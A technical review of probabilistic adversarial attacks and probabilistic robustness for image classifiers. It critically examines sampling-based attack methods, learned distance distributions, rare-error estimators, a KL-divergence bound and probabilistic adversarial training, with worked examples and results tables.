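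Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, work out the limiting cases for an attacker with a fixed budget. Their density is proportional to $e^{\gamma f}$ inside the budget and zero outside it, where $f$ is the loss and $\gamma$ is an inverse temperature. At $\gamma = 0$ this is uniform random noise. As $\gamma$ grows, it converges (under some conditions on the loss) to a uniform distribution over the worst perturbations in the budget, which PGD tries to find. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method, uses the same principle. It starts with a small $\gamma$, so that the sampler can cross regions of low loss, and then raises it slowly. Ding and colleagues call their attacker Bayesian, with uniform noise as the prior, but they concede that $e^{\gamma f}$ is not a usual likelihood, a problem the untargeted $p_{\text{vic}}$ shares.

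When a soft distance penalty replaces the budget, lowering the sampler's temperature can make it fool the classifier less often. In the linear example with $c_1 = 200$ and $c_2 = 1$, the targeted score is lowest at about $u = 0.1$, halfway to the boundary. At temperature 1, noise carries 0.8% of samples over the boundary. At temperature 0.01, the total noise falls from 2.8 to 0.28 and practically no samples cross. With $c_2 = 8$, the score is lowest just past the boundary, at about 0.22, and the same drop in temperature raises the success rate from 92% to nearly 100%. A lower temperature therefore helps the attacker only if the lowest-scoring image fools the classifier.

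### Earlier attacks that sample

Zhang and colleagues write that they introduce a probabilistic perspective on adversarial attacks for the first time. They don't. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, had already written down

$$p(x) \propto \exp\!\left(f(x, y_{\text{ori}}) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert x - x_{\text{ori}} \rVert_2^2\right)$$

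and used Langevin dynamics to sample from it. Apart from a cut-off at very high losses, this is the untargeted $p_{\text{adv}}$ with $c_1 = \gamma/2$ and $c_2 = 1$. It appeared six years before Zhang and colleagues listed the untargeted version among the contributions of their defence paper. (Jagatap and colleagues also multiply the noise by a free scaling factor. Unless that factor is 1, their walk samples at a different temperature from the density they state.)

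Two months later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, wrote adversarial examples as a posterior:

$$p(\tilde{x} \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid \tilde{x})\, p(\tilde{x} \mid x).$$

The factor $p(\tilde{x} \mid x)$ is uniform within the budget. If $y$ is the target label, this is the targeted $p_{\text{adv}}$ at $c_2 = 1$ with a flat $p_{\text{dis}}$. Wang and colleagues define $y$ as the image's own label, which would favour correctly classified images, but their algorithm moves towards higher loss, so this looks like a sign error. They also sample with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of Langevin dynamics. It gives the walker momentum, so the walker can travel a long way between samples. An accept-or-reject test then corrects for the finite step size.

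Older work is less closely related. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) defines a density proportional to $e^{-f(x, y_{\text{ori}})}$, which is high where the classifier is right, the reverse of $p_{\text{vic}}$. The attack searches for a distribution of altered images that raises the expected loss while staying near the original data. In practice, the altered images influence one another as the attack updates them. A single run reduced an adversarially trained MNIST network to about 90.5% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a single run of PGD. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) fits a density inside the budget so that its samples tend to fool the classifier, then draws from it until one does. The method needs only the network's output scores. It treats adversarial examples as samples, but does not use a product of two densities.

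Robey and Chamon (2021) showed in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* that adversarial training is equivalent to a problem over distributions of perturbations, and treated PGD as a special case of a Langevin method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the optimal distribution is generally discontinuous, which makes it hard to sample from in high dimensions.

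The probabilistic view of attacks therefore predates the paper that claims it by several years. Zhang and colleagues added, for images, a $p_{\text{dis}}$ learned from data, but this too has a precedent in text. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) describes a sampler whose target density combines a language model's probability for a sentence with the victim classifier's probability for a wrong label. The language model keeps the sentence fluent, much as a learned $p_{\text{dis}}$ keeps an image natural.

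### A distance learned from data

Pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. If a handwritten "1" on MNIST's 28 by 28 grid is a solid vertical stroke 20 pixels tall, moving it one pixel sideways flips 40 pixels completely. The $L_2$ distance is then $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, and the $L_\infty$ distance is 1, the largest possible. Adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.23$ to every pixel produces about the same $L_2$ distance but fills the image with static. A Gaussian $p_{\text{dis}}$ treats the two images as about equally close to the original.

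However, the product can use any density that is high for images that mean the same as the original, so it doesn't require a formula for distance. The negative logarithm of that density then serves as the distance. Zhang and colleagues drop $c_1$ and write $c$ for $c_2$.

For MNIST they fit an energy-based model to altered copies of a single digit. The copies are shifted, rotated or smoothly warped, and the choice of alterations expresses a person's view of what leaves a digit's meaning intact. Training lowers the energy $E_\theta$ of these copies and raises the energy of images that the model generates itself, because the gradient of the average negative log-likelihood is

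$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{copies}}\!\left[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\right].$$

The minus sign comes from the normalising constant, which depends on $\theta$. After training, $E_\theta$ replaces the distance penalty in the Langevin walk.

For ImageNet they use a diffusion model that has already learned from many photographs, and fine-tune it on the one original. The hope is that it will concentrate on that photograph but keep its general knowledge of how, say, a hamster can vary. This $p_{\text{dis}}$ is harder to combine with $p_{\text{vic}}$. A diffusion model starts from noise $x_T$ and produces a clean image $x_0$ only at the end of $T$ steps, whereas the victim classifier has to judge the clean image. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the clean image at every step,

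$$\hat{x}_{0|t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}},$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the share of the variance that still comes from the image. They then apply the $T$-th root of $p_{\text{vic}}$ to each estimate, which moves the centre of that step's Gaussian slightly.

Early estimates are blurry averages over many possible images, so the $T$ roots don't multiply back to $p_{\text{vic}}(x_0)$, as they would if every estimate equalled the final image. The linear approximation within each step adds its own error, and Zhang and colleagues give no bound on the total error. The ImageNet samples therefore follow $p_{\text{adv}}$ only loosely, and the theorem about Langevin dynamics doesn't cover them. The method is also slow, because each original image needs its own model.

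### The MNIST results

Zhang and colleagues took 20 test images of each digit and altered each one toward each of the nine wrong labels, producing 1,800 examples per method. They attacked an adversarially trained network from Madry's group. They compared their method with PGD, stAdv (an attack that bends the image), and their own framework using a Gaussian $p_{\text{dis}}$. They tuned every method so that about 90% of its examples kept their original meaning, and five annotators then labelled the altered digits. The figures are percentages.

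| Outcome | PGD | stAdv | Gaussian $p_{\text{dis}}$ | Learned $p_{\text{dis}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators saw the original digit | 88.4 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 92.6 |
| Fooled the victim | 25.3 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 100.0 |
| Fooled the same design, ordinary training | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 61.4 |
| Fooled a ResNet, ordinary training | 10.2 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 24.3 |
| Fooled a ResNet, adversarial training | 7.2 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 18.5 |
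| Fooled a network with a certified defence | 10.7 | 20.8 | 12.3 | 39.2 |

The rate is 100% because rejection sampling had already discarded the failures. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many samples they threw away, which would measure the overlap.

The filter also distorts the rest of the table. An example that fools one network is more likely to fool another, and only the learned method's examples had all fooled the victim. If every Gaussian example that fooled another network had also fooled the victim, filtering the Gaussian examples in the same way would raise their success from 17.4% to 58% on the ordinarily trained copy of the victim, and from 10.9% to 36% on the ordinary ResNet. These are upper limits, but the first is close to the learned method's 61.4% and the second is well above its 24.3%. A second filter may have lowered the learned method's success. It kept the examples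 that an auxiliary classifier most confidently gave their original label, which were probably less likely to fool other networks. Without a comparison that filters both methods alike, we can't tell from the table how much the learned $p_{\text{dis}}$ helped.

### The ImageNet results

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues made one untargeted adversarial example from each of 1,000 photographs, none of which showed people. The 2024 theory defines $p_{\text{vic}}$ only for targeted attacks, so this experiment goes beyond it. The victim classifier was a ResNet50. The attacks used for comparison mainly change an image's colours. Annotators saw each original next to its altered version for ten seconds and picked the one they thought a computer had modified. If the two images were indistinguishable, annotators would be wrong 50% of the time.

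| Attack | Annotators picked the wrong photo | Fooled ResNet50 | Average over eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned $p_{\text{dis}}$, $c = 5$ | 31.2% | 84.5% | 51.6% |
| Learned $p_{\text{dis}}$, $c = 10$ | 28.3% | 88.4% | 55.9% |
| Learned $p_{\text{dis}}$, $c = 20$ | 25.4% | 91.3% | 59.6% |
| cAdv | 16.9% | 93.3% | 55.2% |
| ACE | 11.2% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| ColorFool | 6.7% | 90.4% | 50.3% |
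| NCF | 2.6% | 94.2% | 66.2% |

Raising $c$ gives $p_{\text{vic}}$ more weight in the product. Between $c = 5$ and $c = 20$, success rose by 6.8 percentage points against ResNet50 and by 8.0 against the other classifiers, while the annotators' error rate fell by 5.8. At $c = 20$, the learned method beat cAdv against the other classifiers and its images were harder for annotators to spot, so it seems to offer a better trade-off than most of the competing methods. NCF fooled more classifiers, but annotators nearly always spotted its images.

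Zhang and colleagues call their examples minimally detectable, but annotators still found the altered photograph in 69% to 75% of cases. The test is harsher than most real situations, where nobody has the original for comparison. However, the study doesn't establish that the true class stayed the same, as the definition of an adversarial example requires, because nobody asked the annotators what the altered photographs showed.

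### From one photograph to a concept

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) widened $p_{\text{dis}}$ further in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*. They fine-tuned the diffusion model on about 30 varied pictures of one object, such as a particular corgi. Another image generator had made most of these pictures. A sample from $p_{\text{dis}}$ is then a new picture of that corgi, perhaps in a different pose or place. They attacked a ResNet50 with all 780 combinations of 26 objects and 30 target labels, and kept the best of up to ten samples for each combination.

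| Samples per combination | One photograph | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.03% | 81.41% |
| 5 | 50.38% | 96.28% |
| 10 | 59.23% | 97.82% |

Both versions get the same number of tries here, so this comparison is much fairer than the MNIST one. The wider $p_{\text{dis}}$ performs much better even with a single sample. In a user study, the concept examples were also rated more similar to the original, scoring 0.88 or 0.97 depending on how the best sample was chosen, compared with 0.80 for the single-photograph method. Few examples transferred to other classifiers. The highest transfer rate was 11.54%, even when the target label only had to be among a classifier's top five guesses.

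The single-photograph column also shows that the overlap varies widely between combinations of photograph and target. If every combination had the same 26.03% chance of success per sample, ten independent tries would succeed about 95% of the time. The actual figure was 59.23%, so some combinations must be easy while others are close to impossible.

However, a new picture of a corgi in a different place is not an input "changed slightly". If $p_{\text{dis}}$ covered every photograph of a corgi, its overlap with $p_{\text{vic}}$ would simply contain the classifier's ordinary mistakes on corgis. The wider $p_{\text{dis}}$ is, the less the examples in the overlap resemble adversarial examples in the usual sense.

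### What this means for defence

The overlap between a classifier's errors and the neighbourhood of an image depends on which $p_{\text{dis}}$ defines the neighbourhood. In the earlier example of a "1" shifted sideways by one pixel, the density at the shifted digit under a Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.05$ is $e^{-8000}$ times the density at the original. A network could misclassify every shifted digit with no measurable effect on an average over that Gaussian. Real networks may generalise from one kind of change to another, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

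The MNIST experiment gives some evidence that they often don't. Adversarial training limited PGD's success rate against the victim to 25.3%, yet the learned sampler still found a successful example for each of the 1,800 combinations. However, the number of tries it needed is unknown, and annotators no longer read about 7% of the examples as the original digit.

Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation when they discuss defence. Adversarial training works when the designer knows what the attack will look like, and the designers of these classifiers had trained them on conventional pixel changes. A designer who expected the new attack could add examples of it to the training set, but an attacker could then switch to another kind of change. Zhang and colleagues compare this contest to rock-paper-scissors. They warn that training on every known attack could move the training data too far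 from ordinary images, which usually lowers accuracy on the original task. They leave that trade-off to future research.

Zhang and colleagues don't take up this problem in their 2026 defence. They return to squared $L_2$ distance and a Gaussian $p_{\text{dis}}$, so they try to reduce the overlap with pixel noise.

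## Measuring the overlap

The distance distribution and the victim distribution always overlap. A Gaussian $p_{\text{dis}}$ is positive at every point of the pixel cube, and so is $p_{\text{vic}}$, because the exponential of a finite loss is never zero. They overlap even when the classifier makes no mistakes. If a network gives "horse" a probability of 0.99 on every image in the cube, its untargeted $p_{\text{vic}}$ for "horse" has a density of 1 everywhere and overlaps with every $p_{\text{dis}}$.

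The claim that less overlap means more robustness therefore has no definite meaning until we choose a measure of overlap. The most literal choice is the integral of $p_{\text{dis}}\, p_{\text{vic}}$ over the cube, which is the normalising constant of $p_{\text{adv}}$. Zhang and colleagues use the KL divergence with a correction term, and justify it by proving a link to probabilistic robustness (PR), a direct measure of errors.

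### Probabilistic robustness

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring how often a network fails when its input varies at random. For a classifier, they define failure through the logit margin, the largest wrong-class score minus the true-class score:

$$s(x) = \max_{y \neq y_{\text{ori}}} \big[ z_y(x) - z_{y_{\text{ori}}}(x) \big].$$

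The horse photograph with logits of 2 for horse, 1 for deer and 0 for dog has a logit margin of −1. The classifier is fooled when the margin reaches zero, so a tie counts as a failure. PR is the probability that this doesn't happen:

$$\mathrm{PR}(p, s) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}\big(s(x) < 0\big).$$

Here $p$ can be any distribution of perturbed inputs, and Zhang and colleagues use $p_{\text{dis}}$. Webb and colleagues compare each perturbed input with the label the network gave the original, while Zhang and colleagues compare it with the true label. These labels are the same whenever the network classifies the original correctly. The name comes from the slightly later *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019), which requires a network to be robust with at least a stated probability when its inputs come from a stated distribution.

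In the linear horse-and-frog example, noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ moves 0.003% of copies across the decision boundary, so PR is 99.997%. An attacker can still fool this classifier every time by moving the photograph an $L_2$ distance of just over 0.2.

### Estimating rare errors

The obvious way to estimate PR is to draw noisy copies, classify them and count the errors. This works well when errors are common. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 26,500 copies are enough to estimate PR to within one percentage point with 99% confidence.

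A precision of one percentage point is far too coarse for rare errors. If errors have probability $P$ and we draw $N$ noisy copies, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{NP}$, so a relative error of 10% takes $100/P$ copies. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that at $P = 10^{-5}$ this means ten million classifier runs for a single image. The linear example would take about three million. Zhang and colleagues draw only 100 noisy copies per image. That is enough for an average over thousands of test images, but for an image like the one in the linear example, all 100 copies would be classified correctly 99.7% of the time.

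Webb and colleagues get around this with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

1. Draw $N$ noisy copies from $p$ and compute the logit margin of each.
2. Find the margin that only the top 10% of copies exceed, and make it the first level.
3. Discard the other 90% and duplicate the survivors until there are $N$ copies again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that samples from $p$ but rejects any step below the current level. This turns the duplicates into fresh samples.
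5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.

The estimate of $P$ is the product of the fractions that survived. In the linear example, where the logit margin is $40u - 8$ and $u$ is the distance moved towards "frog", an ideal run would look like this:

| Level | Logit margin | Distance $u$ | Fraction that passes | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.44 | 0.064 | 10% | 10% |
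| 2 | −3.35 | 0.116 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | −1.82 | 0.155 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | −0.56 | 0.186 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.200 | 32% | 0.0032% |

The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of $1/P$. Wang, Dong and colleagues estimate that splitting takes roughly 100,000 samples at $P = 10^{-5}$, compared with ten million for plain counting. However, the random walk can add many more classifier runs. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps per level, as in one of the experiments by Webb and colleagues, each new level takes ten million runs. At those settings, splitting is slower than plain counting in the linear example and becomes faster only when errors are rarer than about one in a million. At $P = 10^{-12}$, it needs about a hundred million runs, while plain counting needs a hundred trillion.

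If there are no errors to find, the level would keep rising without ever reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen threshold, and report a probability of zero.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 properties to check. Exact verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain counting with ten billion samples missed eight of the rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain counting. On image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain counting to measure. Splitting needed longer random walks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

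Splitting doesn't always work this well. Wang, Dong and colleagues tuned a traditional version by grid search and found that it consistently overestimated the error rate of an MNIST classifier. Their own version, which chooses the levels by a score computed from a learned representation of the image, reduced the average error of the estimate by a factor of 400 to 500.

Importance sampling, an older alternative, draws samples from a distribution centred near the errors, then reweights them to correct for the shift. With Gaussian noise, this means finding the most probable point in each separate part of the error region, and a neural network's error region can have a huge number of parts. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a search for these points on an MNIST network with only two layers of 20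 neurons. Finding the first 100 took a week, and there were probably many more. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveys other estimators, including some that use the network's gradients to reach the errors faster and others that compute guaranteed bounds layer by layer.

None of these methods makes PR a substitute for worst-case robustness. Webb and colleagues warn that against a capable adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are. The errors might form a set of probability zero, which no amount of random sampling would find.

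### Searching for the least favourable noise

PR depends on the choice of noise, and in most applications nobody knows the right one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, a paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, take the lowest PR over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions that stay within a fixed budget:

$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x_{\text{ori}}) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{PR}(p, s).$$

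The result depends on which distributions $\mathcal{P}$ contains. If it contains every distribution within the budget, it includes those that put all their probability on a single adversarial example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that non-parametric PR is then zero whenever such an example exists, just as worst-case robustness is. Restricting $\mathcal{P}$ to smooth densities helps little. Logits vary continuously, so any image that the classifier clearly gets wrong is surrounded by a small neighbourhood of other errors, and a smooth density can concentrate there.

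In practice, the search imposes the restriction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a small network to set the centres and spreads of a few Gaussians in a low-dimensional space. They enlarge the samples to image size by smooth interpolation and squash them to fit within the budget. Training adjusts the Gaussians to lower the classifier's PR while the classifier stays fixed. The noise can be the same for every image, or depend on the true label, the image or both.

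They report these results for an ordinarily trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, as percentages of the images it originally classified correctly:

| Perturbation | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned noise, same for all images | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned noise, depends on label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned noise, depends on image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
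| Learned noise, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| Ten-step PGD | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

With noise that depends on both, repeated runs at 16/255 averaged 76.29%, against 95.28% for Gaussian noise and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The gap between learned and Gaussian noise can be larger on harder datasets such as Tiny ImageNet, where the same design scored 53.20% with learned noise and 92.26% with Gaussian noise. So a high PR under one kind of noise is weak evidence of a high PR under another, even within the same budget.

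The table also shows that the search ends well above the minimum. Noise that can depend on the image should be at least as damaging as noise that can't, because the search can ignore the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove this ordering for the ideal quantity and write that stronger dependence consistently gave lower estimates. But at all three budgets in the table, noise that depends on the image does less damage than noise that is the same for every image.

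Longer searches also find noise that fools the model more often. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the estimate with three Gaussians fell from 39% after 100 passes through the data to 31% after 300 and 25% after 500. The main experiments used only 50 passes, so their estimates are upper limits on non-parametric PR. An upper limit can't guarantee a minimum level of robustness, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues present the measure as showing one.

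Learned noise is probably most useful for comparing classifiers that all do well under ordinary noise. In slides of the same title, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an adversarially trained ResNet18 scored 99.78% under Gaussian noise, 95.59% under learned noise and 51.53% under AutoAttack. *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 models by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports that adversarial training usually raises both PR and worst-case robustness. The slides call the method much faster than AutoAttack, at 4 seconds compared with 30 for the ordinary ResNet18. But the 4 seconds don't include the search for the noise, which takes 69 seconds per pass, or almost an hour for 50 passes.

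### The KL lower bound

Zhang and colleagues connect PR to the victim distribution in Theorem 2 of their 2026 paper. The theorem needs two more quantities. The first is the differential entropy of $p_{\text{dis}}$,

$$H(p_{\text{dis}}) = -\int p_{\text{dis}}(x) \ln p_{\text{dis}}(x)\, dx,$$

which measures how spread out the density is. On the pixel cube, it is zero for the uniform density and negative for all others. The second is the lowest scaled loss among all the images that fool the classifier,

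$$\gamma_* = \inf_{x:\, s(x) \geq 0} c_2\, f(x, y_{\text{ori}}).$$

If $\gamma_*$ is positive, the theorem states that

$$\mathrm{PR}(p_{\text{dis}}, s) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\ln Z_{\text{vic}} - H(p_{\text{dis}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}} \,\|\, p_{\text{vic}})}{\gamma_*},$$

where $Z_{\text{vic}} = \int e^{c_2 f(u,\, y_{\text{ori}})}\, du$ is the normalising constant of $p_{\text{vic}}$.

The proof starts with the average loss on noisy copies, $\bar f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{dis}}}[f(x, y_{\text{ori}})]$. Cross-entropy is never negative, so leaving out the correctly classified copies can only lower the average. Each remaining copy has a scaled loss of at least $\gamma_*$, and together they have probability $1 - \mathrm{PR}$. Therefore

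$$c_2 \bar f \;\geq\; \int_{s(x) \geq 0} p_{\text{dis}}(x)\, c_2 f(x, y_{\text{ori}})\, dx \;\geq\; \gamma_*\, (1 - \mathrm{PR}).$$

Next, we expand the KL divergence. The logarithm of $p_{\text{vic}}$ is $c_2 f - \ln Z_{\text{vic}}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}} \,\|\, p_{\text{vic}}) = \int p_{\text{dis}} \ln p_{\text{dis}}\, dx - \int p_{\text{dis}} \ln p_{\text{vic}}\, dx = -H(p_{\text{dis}}) - c_2 \bar f + \ln Z_{\text{vic}}.$$

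Solving for $c_2 \bar f$ gives the numerator in the theorem. Substituting it into the first inequality and dividing by $\gamma_*$ completes the proof.

### What the bound amounts to

Moving $\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ to the other side of the last equation gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}} \,\|\, p_{\text{vic}}) - \ln Z_{\text{vic}} = -H(p_{\text{dis}}) - c_2 \bar f.$$

The left side is the quantity that Zhang and colleagues propose to maximise. On the right, the choice of photograph and noise fixes the entropy, so training can change only $\bar f$. Maximising the KL expression is therefore the same as minimising the average loss on noisy copies. Zhang and colleagues state this identity in an appendix.

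The theorem then reduces to Markov's inequality: the probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least $a$ is at most its mean divided by $a$. Here the quantity is the loss, and $a$ is the lowest loss at which the classifier can be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues leave that lowest loss as the unknown $\gamma_*$, on the grounds that a direct link between the logit margin and the loss is very hard to establish. In fact it takes one line. A fooled classifier gives some wrong label at least as much probability as the true one. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the true label gets at most 1/2, and the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. More generally, with $K$ classes,

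$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{s(x)}\big) \;\leq\; f(x, y_{\text{ori}}) \;\leq\; \ln\!\big(1 + (K-1)\, e^{s(x)}\big).$$

With ten classes, a loss below 0.693 means that the classifier is right, and a loss above $\ln 10$, or 2.303, means that it is wrong. Between these values it could be either.

So $\gamma_*$ is at least $c_2 \ln 2$, which also means that the theorem's condition $\gamma_* > 0$ always holds. The constant $c_2$ cancels, leaving

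$$\mathrm{PR} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\bar f}{\ln 2}.$$

This version doesn't mention the victim distribution at all. It gives the following guarantees:

| Mean loss on noisy copies | Guaranteed PR |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 85.6% |
| 0.3 | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 27.9% |
| 0.693 or more | none |

The mean loss alone cannot give a better guarantee. For example, if 14.4% of noisy copies end in a two-way tie and the rest have almost no loss, the mean loss is 0.1 and PR is 85.6%.

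Most classifiers do much better than the guarantee, though. In the linear example, the mean loss of 0.0024 guarantees a PR of 99.66%, but the true error rate is about a hundred times lower than the bound allows. Confident mistakes also make the bound loose. If 1% of copies have a loss of 10 and the rest have almost none, the mean is again 0.1 but PR is 99%. Low confidence in correct answers has the same effect. A classifier with ten classes might give "horse" a probability of 0.2 on every noisy copy and split the rest evenly among the other nine. It would always be right, but its mean loss would be 1.61, which is too high to guarantee anything.

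### Why the KL divergence alone is a poor measure

The abstract of the 2026 paper calls $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}} \| p_{\text{vic}}) - \ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ a lower bound on PR. This can't be literally true, because the expression is usually far above 1. For Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ on a CIFAR-10 image, the entropy is about −4,844 (ignoring the edges of the cube), so the expression is about 4,844 minus the scaled mean loss. The theorem is correct, because it adds the entropy back and divides by $\gamma_*$.

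This constant is also so large that the KL divergence barely depends on the classifier. Suppose $c_2 = 1$ and the loss never exceeds 20. Then both $\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ and $\bar f$ lie between 0 and 20, and the KL divergence lies between 4,824 and 4,864 for every classifier. The divergence is large because the noise occupies a tiny part of the cube, and training can change it by less than 1%.

Even that small change can be misleading. Consider a photograph whose first brightness value is 0.2, with the same noise and $c_2 = 1$, and three classifiers with ten classes. The first has a loss of 0.1 on "horse" everywhere in the cube. The second is identical except that its loss is 5 on the half of the cube where the first brightness value exceeds 0.5, which about one noisy copy in a billion reaches. The third has a loss of 5 everywhere. (A real network's loss would change gradually between the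 two halves, but this would barely affect the comparison.)

| Measure | Loss 0.1 everywhere | Loss 5 on the far half | Loss 5 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{vic}})$ | 4,843.9 | 4,848.1 | 4,843.9 |
| $\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ | 0.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| KL minus $\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ | 4,843.8 | 4,843.8 | 4,838.9 |
| Integral of $p_{\text{dis}}\, p_{\text{vic}}$ | 1 | 0.015 | 1 |

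The second classifier's distributions are the best separated as measured by the KL divergence, but only because it does worse on images unrelated to the photograph. The KL divergence is also the same for the first and third classifiers, although one is always right and the other always wrong. Adding a constant to the loss leaves $p_{\text{vic}}$ unchanged, so no measure that compares only the two normalised densities can distinguish these two classifiers. The integral of the product has the same two problems.

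Subtracting $\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ solves both problems. The third classifier now scores lower than the first, and the second scores the same as the first.

### What the correction term does

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues explain differently why $-\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ matters. They describe $Z_{\text{vic}}$ as the total volume of the classifier's vulnerability across the cube, and $-\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ as a global regulariser, a term that discourages errors everywhere. They compare vulnerability to water in a pool. Pushing it away from the original image raises the level elsewhere, and $-\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ is supposed to limit that rise.

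We can test this by changing the loss on each image by a small amount $\delta f(x)$ and seeing how each quantity responds:

$$\delta \ln Z_{\text{vic}} = c_2 \int p_{\text{vic}}\, \delta f\, dx, \qquad \delta\, \mathrm{KL} = c_2 \int (p_{\text{vic}} - p_{\text{dis}})\, \delta f\, dx.$$

The KL divergence on its own rewards a higher loss wherever $p_{\text{vic}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dis}}$, which is almost the entire cube. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that maximising it alone could encourage errors just beyond the reach of the noise. But when we subtract the first expression from the second, the $p_{\text{vic}}$ terms cancel:

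$$\delta\,(\mathrm{KL} - \ln Z_{\text{vic}}) = -c_2 \int p_{\text{dis}}\, \delta f\, dx.$$

The correction removes the reward for distant errors but does not add a penalty for them. The loss on an image that the noise almost never produces has almost no effect on the complete objective, as the second classifier in the table shows. Training might still change how the classifier treats such images, since the same weights process every image, but the objective does not control that change.

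The comparison with water also fails, because lowering the loss in one place need not raise it elsewhere. Lowering the density $p_{\text{vic}}$ in one place does, since the density has to integrate to 1. If a network lowers its loss near the photograph and changes nothing else, $Z_{\text{vic}}$ falls slightly. A network that gives "horse" a probability near 1 on every image has almost no loss on "horse" anywhere, and its $Z_{\text{vic}}$ is close to 1, the lowest possible value. Such a network does badly on frogs, because the probabilities of all the labels must add up to 1 on each image. This raises the training loss when training includes photographs of frogs, but $Z_{\text{vic}}$ for "horse" does not measure it.

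## Training a classifier to reduce the overlap

Maximising the KL bound means minimising the average loss on noisy copies of each training image. The direct way to do this is noise training, which adds noise from $p_{\text{dis}}$ to an image, computes the loss and adjusts the network. Probabilistic adversarial training (PAT), which Zhang and colleagues derive from the bound, instead trains on samples from $p_{\text{adv}}$ and uses weights to correct for the change of distribution. In the version they ran, the correction is so weak that PAT is very nearly plain adversarial training with an unusual attack.

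### From noisy copies to weighted adversarial samples

The distance distribution doesn't depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, so the gradient of the average loss is just the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[c_2 f(x, y_{\text{ori}})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[c_2 \nabla_\theta f(x, y_{\text{ori}})\big].$$

The next step rewrites this as an average over $p_{\text{adv}}$. Let $M$ be the average of $e^{c_2 f}$ over noisy copies of the photograph. Then $p_{\text{adv}} = p_{\text{dis}}\, e^{c_2 f} / M$, which we can turn around to get $p_{\text{dis}} = p_{\text{adv}}\, M e^{-c_2 f}$. Substituting gives

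$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[c_2 \nabla_\theta f\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{adv}}}\big[M e^{-c_2 f}\, c_2 \nabla_\theta f\big].$$

This is importance sampling. The factor $M e^{-c_2 f}$ gives less weight to high-loss images, exactly to the extent that $p_{\text{adv}}$ oversamples them. Zhang and colleagues differentiate the loss before rewriting it because $p_{\text{adv}}$ depends on $\theta$. In the reverse order, they would also have to differentiate through the sampling distribution, and the usual estimators for this are unstable.

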